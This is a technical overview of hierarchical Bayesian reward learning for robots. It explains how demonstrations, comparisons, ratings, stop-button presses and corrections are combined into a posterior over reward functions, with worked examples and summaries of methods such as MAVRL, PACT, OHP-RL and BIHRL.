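# Hierarchical Bayesian reward learning from human feedback for robots in changing environments

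## Rewards, human feedback and Bayes' rule

Hierarchical Bayesian reward learning is a family of methods that let a robot infer what a person wants from what they do and say. The robot treats each demonstration, comparison, correction or press of the stop button as evidence about a hidden reward function, a rule that scores states, actions or whole behaviours. It keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have. No standard algorithm has this name. The methods all use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, but differ in where they put the hierarchy. They are intended for homes, roads and workplaces, where furniture moves, other people react to the robot, and the user's wishes may change over time.

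### Why objectives are hard to write by hand

A robot with a reward function plans for the behaviour with the highest total score, so whoever writes the function has to settle in advance every trade-off the robot will meet. If the designer of an office delivery robot rewards speed alone, the robot will brush past people at full speed. If the designer adds a penalty for coming close to people, they must decide how many seconds an extra half-metre of clearance is worth, and a value that suits an empty corridor may leave the robot stuck at the edge of a crowded one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as their example of a task that an expert can demonstrate but whose exact trade-offs are hard to write down.

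Mistakes in a hand-written reward can produce absurd behaviour. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, recall an autonomous vehicle that learned to spin rapidly in circles instead of driving down the road. One response is to keep repairing the formula. Another, taken by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, is to treat a hand-written reward as only one source of information about what people want the robot to optimise, alongside the many that human behaviour provides.

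### States, policies and scores

Most of this work models the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. This model consists of a set of states (where the robot, the parcel and the people are), a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the probability of the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

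Immediate reward is a poor guide to that policy, since a quick turn into a short corridor may end in a crowd. The Q-function repairs this. It gives the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q\*(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states, the maximum is over the actions available in each of those states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. In the corridor example, the short route has the higher immediate reward but may have the lower Q-value.

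Researchers usually give the reward itself a simple form. They measure a few features φ of a behaviour, such as its speed and its distance from people, and attach a weight w to each, so that

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The designer chooses the features and the robot learns the weights. In the tidying task in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a person shows a robot which bin each object belongs in, and the features describe how well object and bin match in distance, colour and shape. The designer has to think of the right features, though Huang and colleagues do not consider the linear form restrictive, because in principle it allows any features. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a mini-golf robot whose users assigned scores to eight targets. The shots that maximised a linear reward always landed near the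 corners of the area the robot could reach, so the linear learner kept proposing shots at the boundary. Richer reward functions avoid this but have more parameters, and Bıyık found that Bayesian learning becomes difficult in practice when there are many.

People seldom think about a task one motor command at a time. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an option as a skill that lasts several steps but that a planner can choose as if it were one action. An option has a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. In their example of opening a door, the option is available only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and it ends when the door is open. A subgoal is an intermediate state to aim for during a task, and Sutton and colleagues represent one by assigning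 a value to each state in which an option might end. The robot can then use these values to improve the option's policy. They took the subgoals as given, but one obvious source is a person who breaks the job into parts.

### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary planning derives behaviour from a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers which reward function would explain the behaviour of someone who already does the task well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first machine-learning treatment of this problem and identified its central difficulty, that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

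Several reward functions can explain the same behavior. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give an example with four states in which the expert keeps returning to one of them. From there, the expert's action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The expert may value the state itself or may be using it to reach either of the others, and any of these would explain what an observer sees. Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer, using the expert's actions as evidence.

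Demonstrations can also be impractical, because steering a many-jointed arm by remote control is awkward and few people want to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre. In preference learning, the person only has to look at two behaviours and say which is better. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this to continuous robot motion among other moving agents. Its algorithm constructs each pair of behaviours so that the answer eliminates as much as possible of the remaining space of reward functions. Comparisons take less effort than demonstrations but provide less information. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, whereas a demonstration contains an action for every moment of the task. Palan and colleagues call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient for this reason, and combine comparisons with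 demonstrations.

### A rule for imperfect choices

To learn from a choice, the robot needs a likelihood: the probability that a person with a given reward function would make that choice. A rule on which people always pick the best alternative will not do, because a single slip would then exclude the true reward function for good. The usual replacement is the Boltzmann rule. For a set C of alternatives and a reward function R,

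P(c | R) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)), summing over every c′ in C

The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the person chooses the higher-scoring alternative. At β = 0 every alternative is equally likely, and as β grows the best one takes almost all the probability. With two behaviours A and B the formula shrinks to what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[R(A) − R(B)]))

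The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in score. They are near 50% when the scores are almost equal and approach certainty as the difference grows, which fits the common experience that people make more mistakes on hard choices. Doubling every weight while halving β leaves these probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish strong preferences from reliable choosing, and the designer has to fix the scale of either the weights or β.

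For demonstrations, Ramachandran and Amir apply the same exponential rule to single actions, replacing the score with the Q-value. The Q-value includes later rewards, so it reflects why a sensible person might take an action with little immediate reward. Jeon and colleagues extend the rule to physical corrections, spoken instructions and the off switch by considering what else the person could have done.

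Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Among the distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, which means it assumes nothing further about how the person chooses. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. The derivation covers people whose errors have no pattern. Real people also err systematically, and the robot can then become confident of the wrong reward function.

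### Updating on an answer

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into learning. The prior P(R) holds the probabilities before the feedback and the posterior P(R | c) those after it:

P(R | c) = P(c | R) · P(R) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The prior expresses background knowledge about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer knows nothing, one concentrated near zero when most states hardly matter, and a two-peaked one when a few goal states matter a great deal.

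Suppose the delivery robot has just two hypotheses about what the office manager wants, "keep well clear of people" and "be fast", each with probability 0.5. It shows her two ways of passing a colleague in a corridor, a wide, slow arc and a quick pass at close range, and she chooses the arc. The arc scores 1 higher than the quick pass under "keep well clear of people" and 1 lower under "be fast", and β = 1.

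By the two-item formula, a manager who wants clearance picks the arc with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. A manager who wants speed picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.269. Bayes' rule gives

P(keep clear | arc) = (0.731 × 0.5) / (0.731 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.5) = 0.731

If she gives the same answer to a second, equally informative question, 0.731 becomes the new prior:

(0.731 × 0.731) / (0.731 × 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.269) = 0.881

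Each such answer multiplies the odds in favour of clearance by e, about 2.7. The size of this update depends on the assumed β. If the designer had set β to 3, the first answer would have raised the robot's probability for clearance to 0.953. With β at 0.5 it would have risen only to 0.622, and with β at zero it would not have changed. A designer who overrates the person's reliability therefore makes the robot too confident too soon.

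The robot still has to act while it is unsure. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward function, weighted by the posterior probabilities. After one answer, the arc's average advantage is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × (−1) = 0.462, so the robot takes the arc. After two answers, the advantage is 0.762. The theorem covers acting on present beliefs and doesn't account for the value of asking another question first.

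Real problems have continuous weights or thousands of states, so nobody can list every hypothesis and sum over them. Ramachandran and Amir instead sample from the posterior with a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each step needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so Z cancels. They tested the method on randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, where it recovered both the rewards and a good policy more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The demonstrators were two imperfect programs, one that had stopped learning early and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method tolerates those two flaws, but it did not test human demonstrators.

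### Where the hierarchy sits, and what can change

The delivery example is flat because it has one person, one reward function, and unrelated questions. We can add a hierarchy to it at three points.

The hierarchy may be in the task. Someone tidying a kitchen clears the table, loads the dishwasher and wipes the worktop, and has preferences about which job comes next and how to do each one, such as how to stack the plates. A robot that learns at the level of options and subgoals can keep these two kinds of preference separate.

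The hierarchy may be in the statistical model. A hierarchical prior has parameters that the robot learns from several people or tasks, so evidence about one household informs its first guess about the next. For example, a robot that has learned how close people in many other homes let a machine come does not have to start from a prior probability of 0.5 in a new home. The layers can also describe a single person. A driver may be calm on Sunday and rushed on Monday, and each of these temporary states, or modes, can have its own reward function.

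The hierarchy may also lie in the questions. Bıyık uses hierarchical queries, in which a person chooses between behaviours and then chooses between ways of continuing the one they picked. In a driving simulator, somebody who has chosen to let another car merge would next compare ways of driving behind it. A robot can ask such chained questions about a task with no subtasks, and it can learn subtasks without a prior from other people, so one kind of hierarchy doesn't imply another.

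"Changing environments" can cover three kinds of change. In an environment shift, the surroundings change while the person's wishes stay the same, as when someone moves the sofa or rain makes a road slippery. A learned reward function is most useful here, because the robot can keep the weights and compute a new policy. Other agents may also start to behave differently, as when the driver in the next lane begins to close gaps. Models of other agents can also be wrong from the start. Bıyık mentions autonomous cars that fail to change lanes because they do not account for other drivers slowing down if they nudge in. Finally, the person's preferences may change, either temporarily, as when a passenger who is late for a train accepts harder braking, or more lastingly, as when a passenger who has owned the car for a year comes to want a brisker ride.

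Changes in the person cause the most trouble for the update above, because it multiplies the evidence from successive answers as if they all came from one fixed reward function. Suppose the office manager chooses the arc on Monday but the quick pass on Tuesday because of a deadline. The two answers cancel, and the robot's probability returns to exactly 0.5. The robot can't tell whether the manager's priorities have shifted or the manager is answering at random.

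Most methods treat only one or two of these changes. Ramachandran and Amir point out that an agent that knows the reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes, but they assume that the demonstrator's policy never changes. Bıyık drops that assumption for users who switch between modes by learning reward dynamics, which consist of a set of reward functions and a rule for the switches. For this, he relies on comparisons rather than demonstrations, because it is unclear how a person with shifting rewards generates a demonstration.

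## Combining demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops in one estimate

People who work near a robot give feedback in whatever form is convenient. The office manager may steer the delivery robot down a corridor, compare two of its routes on a screen, rate a trip, and press the stop button when it rushes at a colleague. The robot can combine all of this feedback into one estimate if it has a likelihood for each kind and every likelihood depends on the same hidden reward function.

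### Feedback as a choice between behaviours

Jeon and colleagues derive such likelihoods from a single definition, reward-rational choice, which treats a piece of feedback as a choice the person makes from a set of alternatives by the Boltzmann rule. The set is explicit when the robot shows two routes and asks for the better one. When the manager demonstrates a route, the set is implicit and contains all the routes she could have steered.

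A reward function scores robot behaviours, and pressing a button is not one of them. The definition therefore includes a grounding function, which translates each alternative into a behaviour or a range of behaviours. When the manager presses the stop button, her choice translates into the robot's path so far followed by standing still. Doing nothing would translate into the path the robot was about to take, so her press is an ordinary comparison between those two paths. The instruction "avoid the rug" translates into all paths that stay off the rug, each equally likely. Jeon and colleagues also apply this method to a carpet nobody has walked on, which is evidence that people have chosen to walk around it.

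The options a person could have chosen limit what the robot can learn from their choice. Jeon and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the reward depends on crossing a rug, dirtying it and reaching a goal. When a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the robot can learn about the rug but not about the goal. It can learn about both from a demonstration, since the person could also have demonstrated paths that miss the goal. The designer has to guess which options the person was implicitly choosing from, and a wrong guess can lead the robot to learn the wrong reward.

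### Four likelihoods

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) write out likelihoods for four kinds of feedback. For comparisons, they apply the Bradley–Terry model to the total rewards of two stretches of behaviour, so the answer does not reveal which moment of the preferred stretch earned the reward. When they learned rewards for a grid world from comparisons alone, the learned rewards could be high for squares that the robot often crossed but had no reason to aim for.

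For a demonstration ξ, the likelihood is a product of Boltzmann choices, one for each state s and action a along the way:

P(ξ | R) = Π [exp(β·Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q\*(s, b))], summing over every action b available in s

This constrains the reward tightly along the demonstrated path. Places the demonstrator never visited remain almost unconstrained.

Ratings need a different formula. Suppose the person grades a behaviour ξ from 1 to K. The ordered logit model assumes that the person perceives the total reward R(ξ) with some random error and gives grade k when the perceived value falls between two cutpoints, κₖ₋₁ and κₖ. With F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

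P(grade k | ξ, R) = F(κₖ − R(ξ)) − F(κₖ₋₁ − R(ξ))

The lowest cutpoint is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity. The others need not be evenly spaced, since many people rarely give the top grade. Grades rank behaviours but don't measure how far apart they are in reward, and two trips with the same grade may still differ a good deal. In the grid world, ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it.

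For stops, Baur and colleagues borrow the idea of a hazard from survival statistics: the probability that the person intervenes now, given that they have not done so yet. The hazard rises with the robot's accumulated mistakes. The shortfall of an action is the value it gives up compared with the best action in that state:

Δ(s, a) = max Q\*(s, b) − Q\*(s, a)

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ(sₜ, aₜ)), summing over steps t = 1 to τ

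P(stop at τ | R) = h(τ) · Π (1 − h(t)), multiplying over steps t before τ

A larger λ describes a less forgiving supervisor, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how slowly the weight of old mistakes decays. The simulations used ρ = 0.1, so a mistake one step back counts a tenth as much as a new one. If nobody stops the robot, the likelihood is the product of all the 1 − h(t), so an uninterrupted run is mild evidence of approval. A stop marks behaviour as bad without indicating what would have been better. If every action so far was optimal under some reward function, the hazard under that function is exactly zero, so a single accidental stop would permanently rule that function out.

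### Corrections and their timing

People also correct robots by pushing them. Jeon and colleagues treat a push as a choice among all the displacements the person could have applied to the arm. The grounding function spreads the chosen displacement smoothly along the path while holding both ends in place, and the Boltzmann rule then compares the resulting path with the paths the other displacements would have produced. Because the end point stays fixed, a correction gives no information about the goal.

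This likelihood uses the direction of the push but ignores its timing. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn both into comparisons. They assume that, at each of 30 matched points after the intervention, the person prefers the corrected path to the one the robot had planned. They also assume that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before the intervention, so each moment ranks above the next. A variant lets the behaviour's value rise to a peak before it falls.

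Wang and Fitzgerald tested these assumptions on 876 corrections by 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. The tasks were to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict how soon they would step in. The point-by-point comparisons from after the intervention did well at inferring the goal. The assumption of steady decline predicted timing best, and it beat the peak variant on both tasks. A model that used both periods did well on both tasks, including with people who were not in the training data, but it was not significantly better on either task than the best model built on one period. Its advantage is that a single model can do both tasks. Because Wang and Fitzgerald worked from recordings, they did not test whether a robot that acted on the learned values would need fewer corrections.

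### Multiplying the evidence

If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate likelihoods:

P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) · P(demonstrations | R) · P(comparisons | R) · P(ratings | R) · P(stops | R)

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to the constant Z". In the office robot example, the two hypotheses are again "keep well clear of people" and "be fast", each with probability 0.5, and β = 1. The quick pass scores −0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, and the wide arc scores the reverse.

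The manager prefers the arc in a comparison and gives a quick pass the lowest of three grades, with cutpoints at −0.5 and 0.5. She also stops another quick pass at its second step. Each step of that pass falls short of the best action by 0.5 if she wants clearance and by 0.1 if she wants speed, with λ and ρ both 1. She then steers the robot through four steps of the arc. At each step she has one alternative, which is worse by 0.5 if she wants clearance and better by 0.5 if she wants speed.

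| Feedback | Probability if "keep clear" | Probability if "be fast" | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: arc preferred | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.72 |
| Rating: quick pass gets lowest grade | 0.500 | 0.269 | 1.86 |
| Stop: second step of a quick pass | 0.383 | 0.164 | 2.34 |
| Demonstration: four steps of the arc | 0.150 | 0.020 | 7.39 |

Multiplying the factors gives odds of about 87 to 1, which raises the robot's probability for clearance to 0.989. A middle grade would not have shifted the odds, because it has probability 0.231 under either hypothesis. The demonstration has the largest effect because it contains four choices.

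The likelihoods determine how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, so nobody had to set that number directly. But the noise settings act much like weights. If the designer assumed β = 3 for demonstrations and kept the other settings the same, the same four steps would multiply the odds by 403.

Multiplying the likelihoods relies on the strong assumption that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. A manager in a bad mood may grade harshly and stop the robot early for the same reason, and the product then counts her mood twice. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is itself informative. If someone presses the stop button instead of gently pushing the robot, that choice suggests that stopping was the better remedy. Multiplying the likelihoods ignores this information, but Jeon and colleagues show how to include it by also modeling the choice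 of feedback type.

Different kinds of feedback may also contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate robot videos from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. In about 20% of the pairs, the ratings reversed the order given by the comparison. Their method keeps the comparisons, which agreed better with human experts, and adjusts the ratings as little as possible until no reversal remains. If four videos have ratings 2, 1, 5 and 3 but the comparisons put the first above the fourth, the ratings become 3, 1, 5 and 3. Bayesian inference can instead use both sets of labels unchanged. Contradictory labels then partly cancel and the posterior stays broader, provided the assumed noise levels are about right.

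### Approximating the posterior

With continuous rewards, Z is an integral with no general formula. Demonstrations and stops add a second difficulty because their likelihoods contain Q\*. The robot must solve a planning problem to find Q\* for each candidate reward function.

The random walk that Ramachandran and Amir used is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Z cancels at every step, but Q\* does not and may need to be recomputed, so a walk of 10,000 steps can require solving 10,000 planning problems. But a long enough walk reproduces the true posterior whatever its shape, even if it has several separate peaks.

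Laplace's method takes far less computation. The robot finds the single most probable reward function and fits a normal distribution around it, which is wide if the posterior's peak is flat and narrow if it is sharp. For example, suppose one unknown weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, β = 1, and the person prefers a behaviour with one more unit of the feature. Laplace's method then gives a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.90, while the exact values are 0.41 and 0.91. The method does badly when the posterior has two peaks, because it describes only one of them.

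Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The designer picks a convenient family of distributions q, and the computer adjusts q to maximise

E[log P(feedback | R)] − KL(q ‖ P(R))

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the feedback over reward functions drawn from q. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior. "Amortised" means that a neural network produces q for any state and action, so the robot trains one network instead of fitting a separate distribution for each state.

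### What MAVRL does

Baur and colleagues build MAVRL on this last approach, extending an earlier method that used only demonstrations. One network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. A second network estimates Q-values. Training maximises the sum of the four log-likelihoods, minus the divergence from the prior, plus a term that favours agreement between the two networks. The networks agree when the reward for a step is close to Q(s, a) − γ·Q(s′, a′), the value before the step minus the discounted value after it. Both networks learn together, so the training loop does not have to solve a planning problem.

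MAVRL gains speed by restricting the shape of the posterior. It gives each state and action its own bell curve and draws from these curves independently, so it can represent doubt about two squares but not the belief that exactly one of them is the goal. Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, where several distinct rewards explain the same behaviour, requires beliefs of that kind.

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL in three grid worlds and three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They trained a policy on each learned reward and scored it on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches a near-optimal policy trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL scored between 95.3 and 100 on the grids and between 93.5 and 100 on the control problems.

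Adding more types of feedback did not always help. On the spacecraft task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, better than the 93.5 for all four types together. Part of the headline gain from combining types also comes from having more feedback. On the grids, the combined models learned from 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while each single-type model learned only from feedback of its own type. When Baur and colleagues gave every model the same total number of feedback samples, one informative type often beat a mixture on the grids, and mixtures did about as well as the best single type on the control problems.

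The gain in speed is clearer. MAVRL took under 5 seconds for each grid world, compared with about 155 for MCMC, and its scores were comparable or better. On the spacecraft task, where MCMC was impractical, MAVRL took 46.5 seconds. Baur and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each type of feedback and averaged the results. On the grid with a cliff, averaging scored 54.9, compared with 100 for joint inference. Separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales, so averaging them can combine values that are not comparable.

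The corruption test made one kind of feedback much less reliable while MAVRL kept its old assumptions. The simulated person made comparisons almost at random, with β = 0.01, while the model assumed β = 5. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the assumed β was 10. Ratings had extra noise, and stops were less frequent than the model assumed. On the two grids with published figures in the main results, the model trained on all four types of feedback kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. Corrupted demonstrations cut its performance to 38% of the original level on the cliff grid and 50% on a grid with sparse rewards, about as low as when all four types were corrupted at once. Models trained on comparisons, ratings or stops alone kept between 22% and 79% of their performance when that feedback was corrupted.

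Baur and colleagues conclude that uncorrupted feedback makes up for corrupted feedback. The cliff grid results support this conclusion, because the four-type model still scored 90 or more there, while an uncorrupted demonstration alone scored 80.4. The sparse grid is weaker evidence because a demonstration alone scored 95.0 on it, so the model could have ignored all other feedback and done about as well. The collapse under bad demonstrations is consistent with the calculation in the office example. Every step of a demonstration adds a factor, and an assumed β of 10 makes those factors extreme.

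A program generated all the feedback, both here and in further tests with altered physics, using the same kinds of formula that MAVRL used to interpret it. Except in the corruption test, the model of the person was therefore close to correct by construction, which designers cannot count on with real people.

### Robots that keep no posterior

Most neural reward models keep a single best estimate of the reward. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start from a rough reward r₀, which may come from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations, and train a network on comparisons to add a correction. They derive this from Bayes' rule, with r₀ as the centre of the prior and the corrected reward as the peak of the posterior. The method doesn't use the posterior's width, so the robot receives one number for each action, with no indication of how many comparisons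 support it.

Prior knowledge helps even in this reduced form. On a simulated button-pressing task with 10% of the comparison labels wrong, an existing method succeeded 16% of the time, and the version with a hand-written r₀ succeeded 98.8% of the time. With 15% of the labels wrong, the success rates fell to 2.3% and 46%. Cao and colleagues also tested the method in simulation with five volunteers, and it learned faster than its baseline from 400 comparisons. For their tests on a physical arm, they trained the policies in simulation on computer-generated labels.

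Two methods from 2026 learn from human takeovers on real robots without estimating a reward function for the person. In both, the robot practises a task by trial and error and receives a reward only on success, and an operator can take control. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that if the operator rescues a failing attempt, the final success also raises the estimated value of the mistakes that made the rescue necessary.

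The PACT method first trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. When estimated progress drops before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as suspect. It then treats the takeover as a comparison in which the operator's action is preferred to the robot's. If the robot's Q-values rank the two actions the other way round, PACT subtracts the gap from the value targets of the suspect steps, with the largest deductions at the end of the stretch. A separate term pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one.

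On five tasks with a real arm, PACT raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5% compared with HIL-SERL, an earlier system that adds takeovers to the training data without these corrections. The operator's share of control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. The value estimates did not become more accurate overall. HIL-SERL overestimated the suspect steps on all five tasks, while PACT underestimated them, with a larger error on four of the five. Liu and colleagues accept that the correction gives a direction, not a precise value.

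Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, address a different question, namely how much a takeover should still count once the robot has improved. They train a gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each state, that scales the pull towards the operator's action. In states where the operator took over, the target for the gate is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, operator's action) − Q(s, robot's current action)]))

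This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, used here to weight a training signal rather than as a likelihood. The signal weakens as the robot's own action gets closer in value to the operator's.

On a Franka arm working without help after training, OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. The best rival scored 100%, 46% and 66%, so OHP-RL had a clear lead only on the ball task. On the sandbag task, OHP-RL was less affected when operators merely steered the arm out of danger instead of back towards the right path. Its success rate fell to 52%, while that of SILRI, the rival that had scored 66%, fell to 30%. SILRI imitates the operator's actions, so it does worse when those actions are only roughly right. Operator takeovers were not enough by themselves, since OHP-RL pressed the bell in only 34% of attempts without the reward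 for success.

PACT and OHP-RL learn from camera images on physical robots, without having to model every way a person might respond. Baur and colleagues have shown nothing comparable for MAVRL, and neither robot study compared its method with a Bayesian one, so no direct comparison exists. However, PACT and OHP-RL each produce a policy for one task, for which the designer has already defined success. They do not produce a separate estimate of the person's wishes that a planner could reuse elsewhere, or a measure of uncertainty that the robot could use to decide when to ask a question. MAVRL does produce such a measure, but Baur and colleagues have not yet used it to decide what to ask.

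## Inferring preferences from people who plan in subtasks

The likelihood for demonstrations in MAVRL treats every step as a new choice among all the available actions. People rarely act this way. Someone crossing a city chooses between a few familiar ways of travelling. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of a person who takes a taxi because they didn't think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would have been faster. An algorithm that models this person as comparing every possible journey can explain the choice only through the reward function, so it wrongly infers that they like sitting in taxis.

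The Boltzmann rule does not cover systematic errors such as habits. A habit makes a person depart from the best route in the same way every time, so further demonstrations make the robot more certain of the wrong conclusion instead of correcting it.

### A driver who goes by way of work

Cundy and Filan study this problem in the taxi world, a standard test for planning with subtasks. A taxi moves around a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four landmarks (R, G, B and Y) and wants to go to a randomly chosen one. The driver loses 1 point for each move and 10 for trying to pick up or set down the passenger in the wrong place, and gains 20 for a delivery.

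Up to five cells carry no penalty for entering, perhaps because they have little traffic or because the driver enjoys them. The observer knows everything about the reward except which cells these are. Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million possible reward functions, but they count the same cells in a different order as a different reward. Ignoring order, there are 68,406 possible sets of cells.

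The driver also has a few routines. One of them, "Go to B₁", leads to the cell just east of B. Cundy and Filan suggest that the driver might work at B₁ and so know the way well. To reach B, the driver goes to B₁ and then one cell west, even when another route is shorter. An observer who doesn't know about the routine sees the taxi enter cells it didn't need to, and infers that entering them carries no penalty.

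### Summing over hidden choices

In Cundy and Filan's model, the driver chooses among the six single actions and some options (the multi-step skills defined earlier). The choice follows the Boltzmann rule, with each one's Q-value as its score.

This Q-value is the reward the driver can expect after choosing o if they make all later choices by the same imperfect rule, whereas the Q\* of earlier sections assumes perfect choices from then on. This difference explains why a roundabout routine can be attractive. A driver who steers cell by cell risks a mistake in every cell, but a well-practised routine runs reliably once it has begun. Cundy and Filan therefore give each option either a fixed route or a higher β than the driver's other choices. A longer route can then have the higher expected reward even if none of its cells is free.

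The observer sees the driver's moves but not the choices behind them. Three moves that end at B₁ could be three separate decisions, a single decision to go to B₁, or one or two single moves followed by a decision to go to B₁. Cundy and Filan's algorithm, Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (BIHRL), lists all these possibilities. It starts at the first state of the observed path and finds every option that could have taken the driver along exactly that path to a later state. It stores each option with the state it leads to. At the next state, it extends every stored sequence in the same way, continuing to the end of the path.

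The likelihood is then a sum over the hidden sequences h:

P(path | R) = Σ P(path | h) · P(h | R)

P(h | R) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the options in the sequence. P(path | h) is the probability that those options produce the observed moves. It equals 1 if every option follows a fixed route and may be smaller if the moves within an option are partly random.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the sum can matter. The driver crosses three cells on the way to B₁. Under the first hypothesis, the driver loses 1 point in every cell. Under the second, the driver loses no points in the cells on this route. In each cell, the driver starts "Go to B₁" with probability 0.4 under both hypotheses. The driver chooses the next move along the route as a single action with probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second.

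| Hidden sequence | Every cell costs 1 | The route is free |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to B₁" from the start | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| One single move, then "Go to B₁" | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Two single moves, then "Go to B₁" | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Three single moves | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Total | 0.445 | 0.583 |

The path favours the free route by only 1.3 to 1, so if both hypotheses began at 0.5, the free route now has probability 0.567. An observer whose model has no options would spread the missing 0.4 over the single actions, which raises the probability of each observed move to 1/6 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second. The odds are then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, and the free route gets probability 0.964. After five such trips, the odds exceed 14 million to 1 without options and are about 4 to 1 with them. A few trips by other routes could easily reverse the 4 to 1 odds, but not the 14 million to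 1 odds.

To search through the reward functions, BIHRL uses a version of Ramachandran and Amir's random walk and computes this sum again at every step.

The sum takes much more computation as the number of options grows. If a map has m landmarks and the driver can start a routine towards each of them from n cells, Cundy and Filan put the number of hidden sequences at nᵐ. Ten landmarks with five starting cells each would give almost 10 million sequences. A real person could have a routine for reaching any place, so in general the computation grows exponentially with the number of states. The algorithm could drop improbable sequences as it runs, but Cundy and Filan warn that this is safe only if the designer is already very confident in the model of the person.

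### How well it recovers the reward

Cundy and Filan tested BIHRL on five trips by a simulated driver who planned with options. When given the options, BIHRL kept assigning a high probability to the true reward function as it processed more trips. Ordinary Bayesian inference assigned the true reward function a lower and lower probability, as expected from the small example.

An observer would not normally have a list of the driver's routines, so in a second test BIHRL inferred the routines and the reward together. It gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, whereas ordinary inference gave it less than 0.03. However, BIHRL's prior allowed at most three options, each a direct route to one of 16 cells near the landmarks, which makes only 697 possible sets of options. Without that restriction, an option could prescribe any of six actions in each of the taxi world's 500 states, giving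 6⁵⁰⁰ possible fixed policies. The 0.55 result also depends on the observer using the driver's true β. The test therefore shows that a robot can infer somebody's reward function without knowing their routines if it has a short list of plausible ones, but not that it could discover the routines without such a list.

Cundy and Filan tested this approach on real people using Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. They modelled a player who loses 1 point per click and gains 20 on the target page. They added options for travelling to the m pages that appeared most often in the training games, such as "United States" and "Europe". The model fitted the training games best with about 150 such options. They consider this number reasonable, since a typical player may know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate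 to them expertly.

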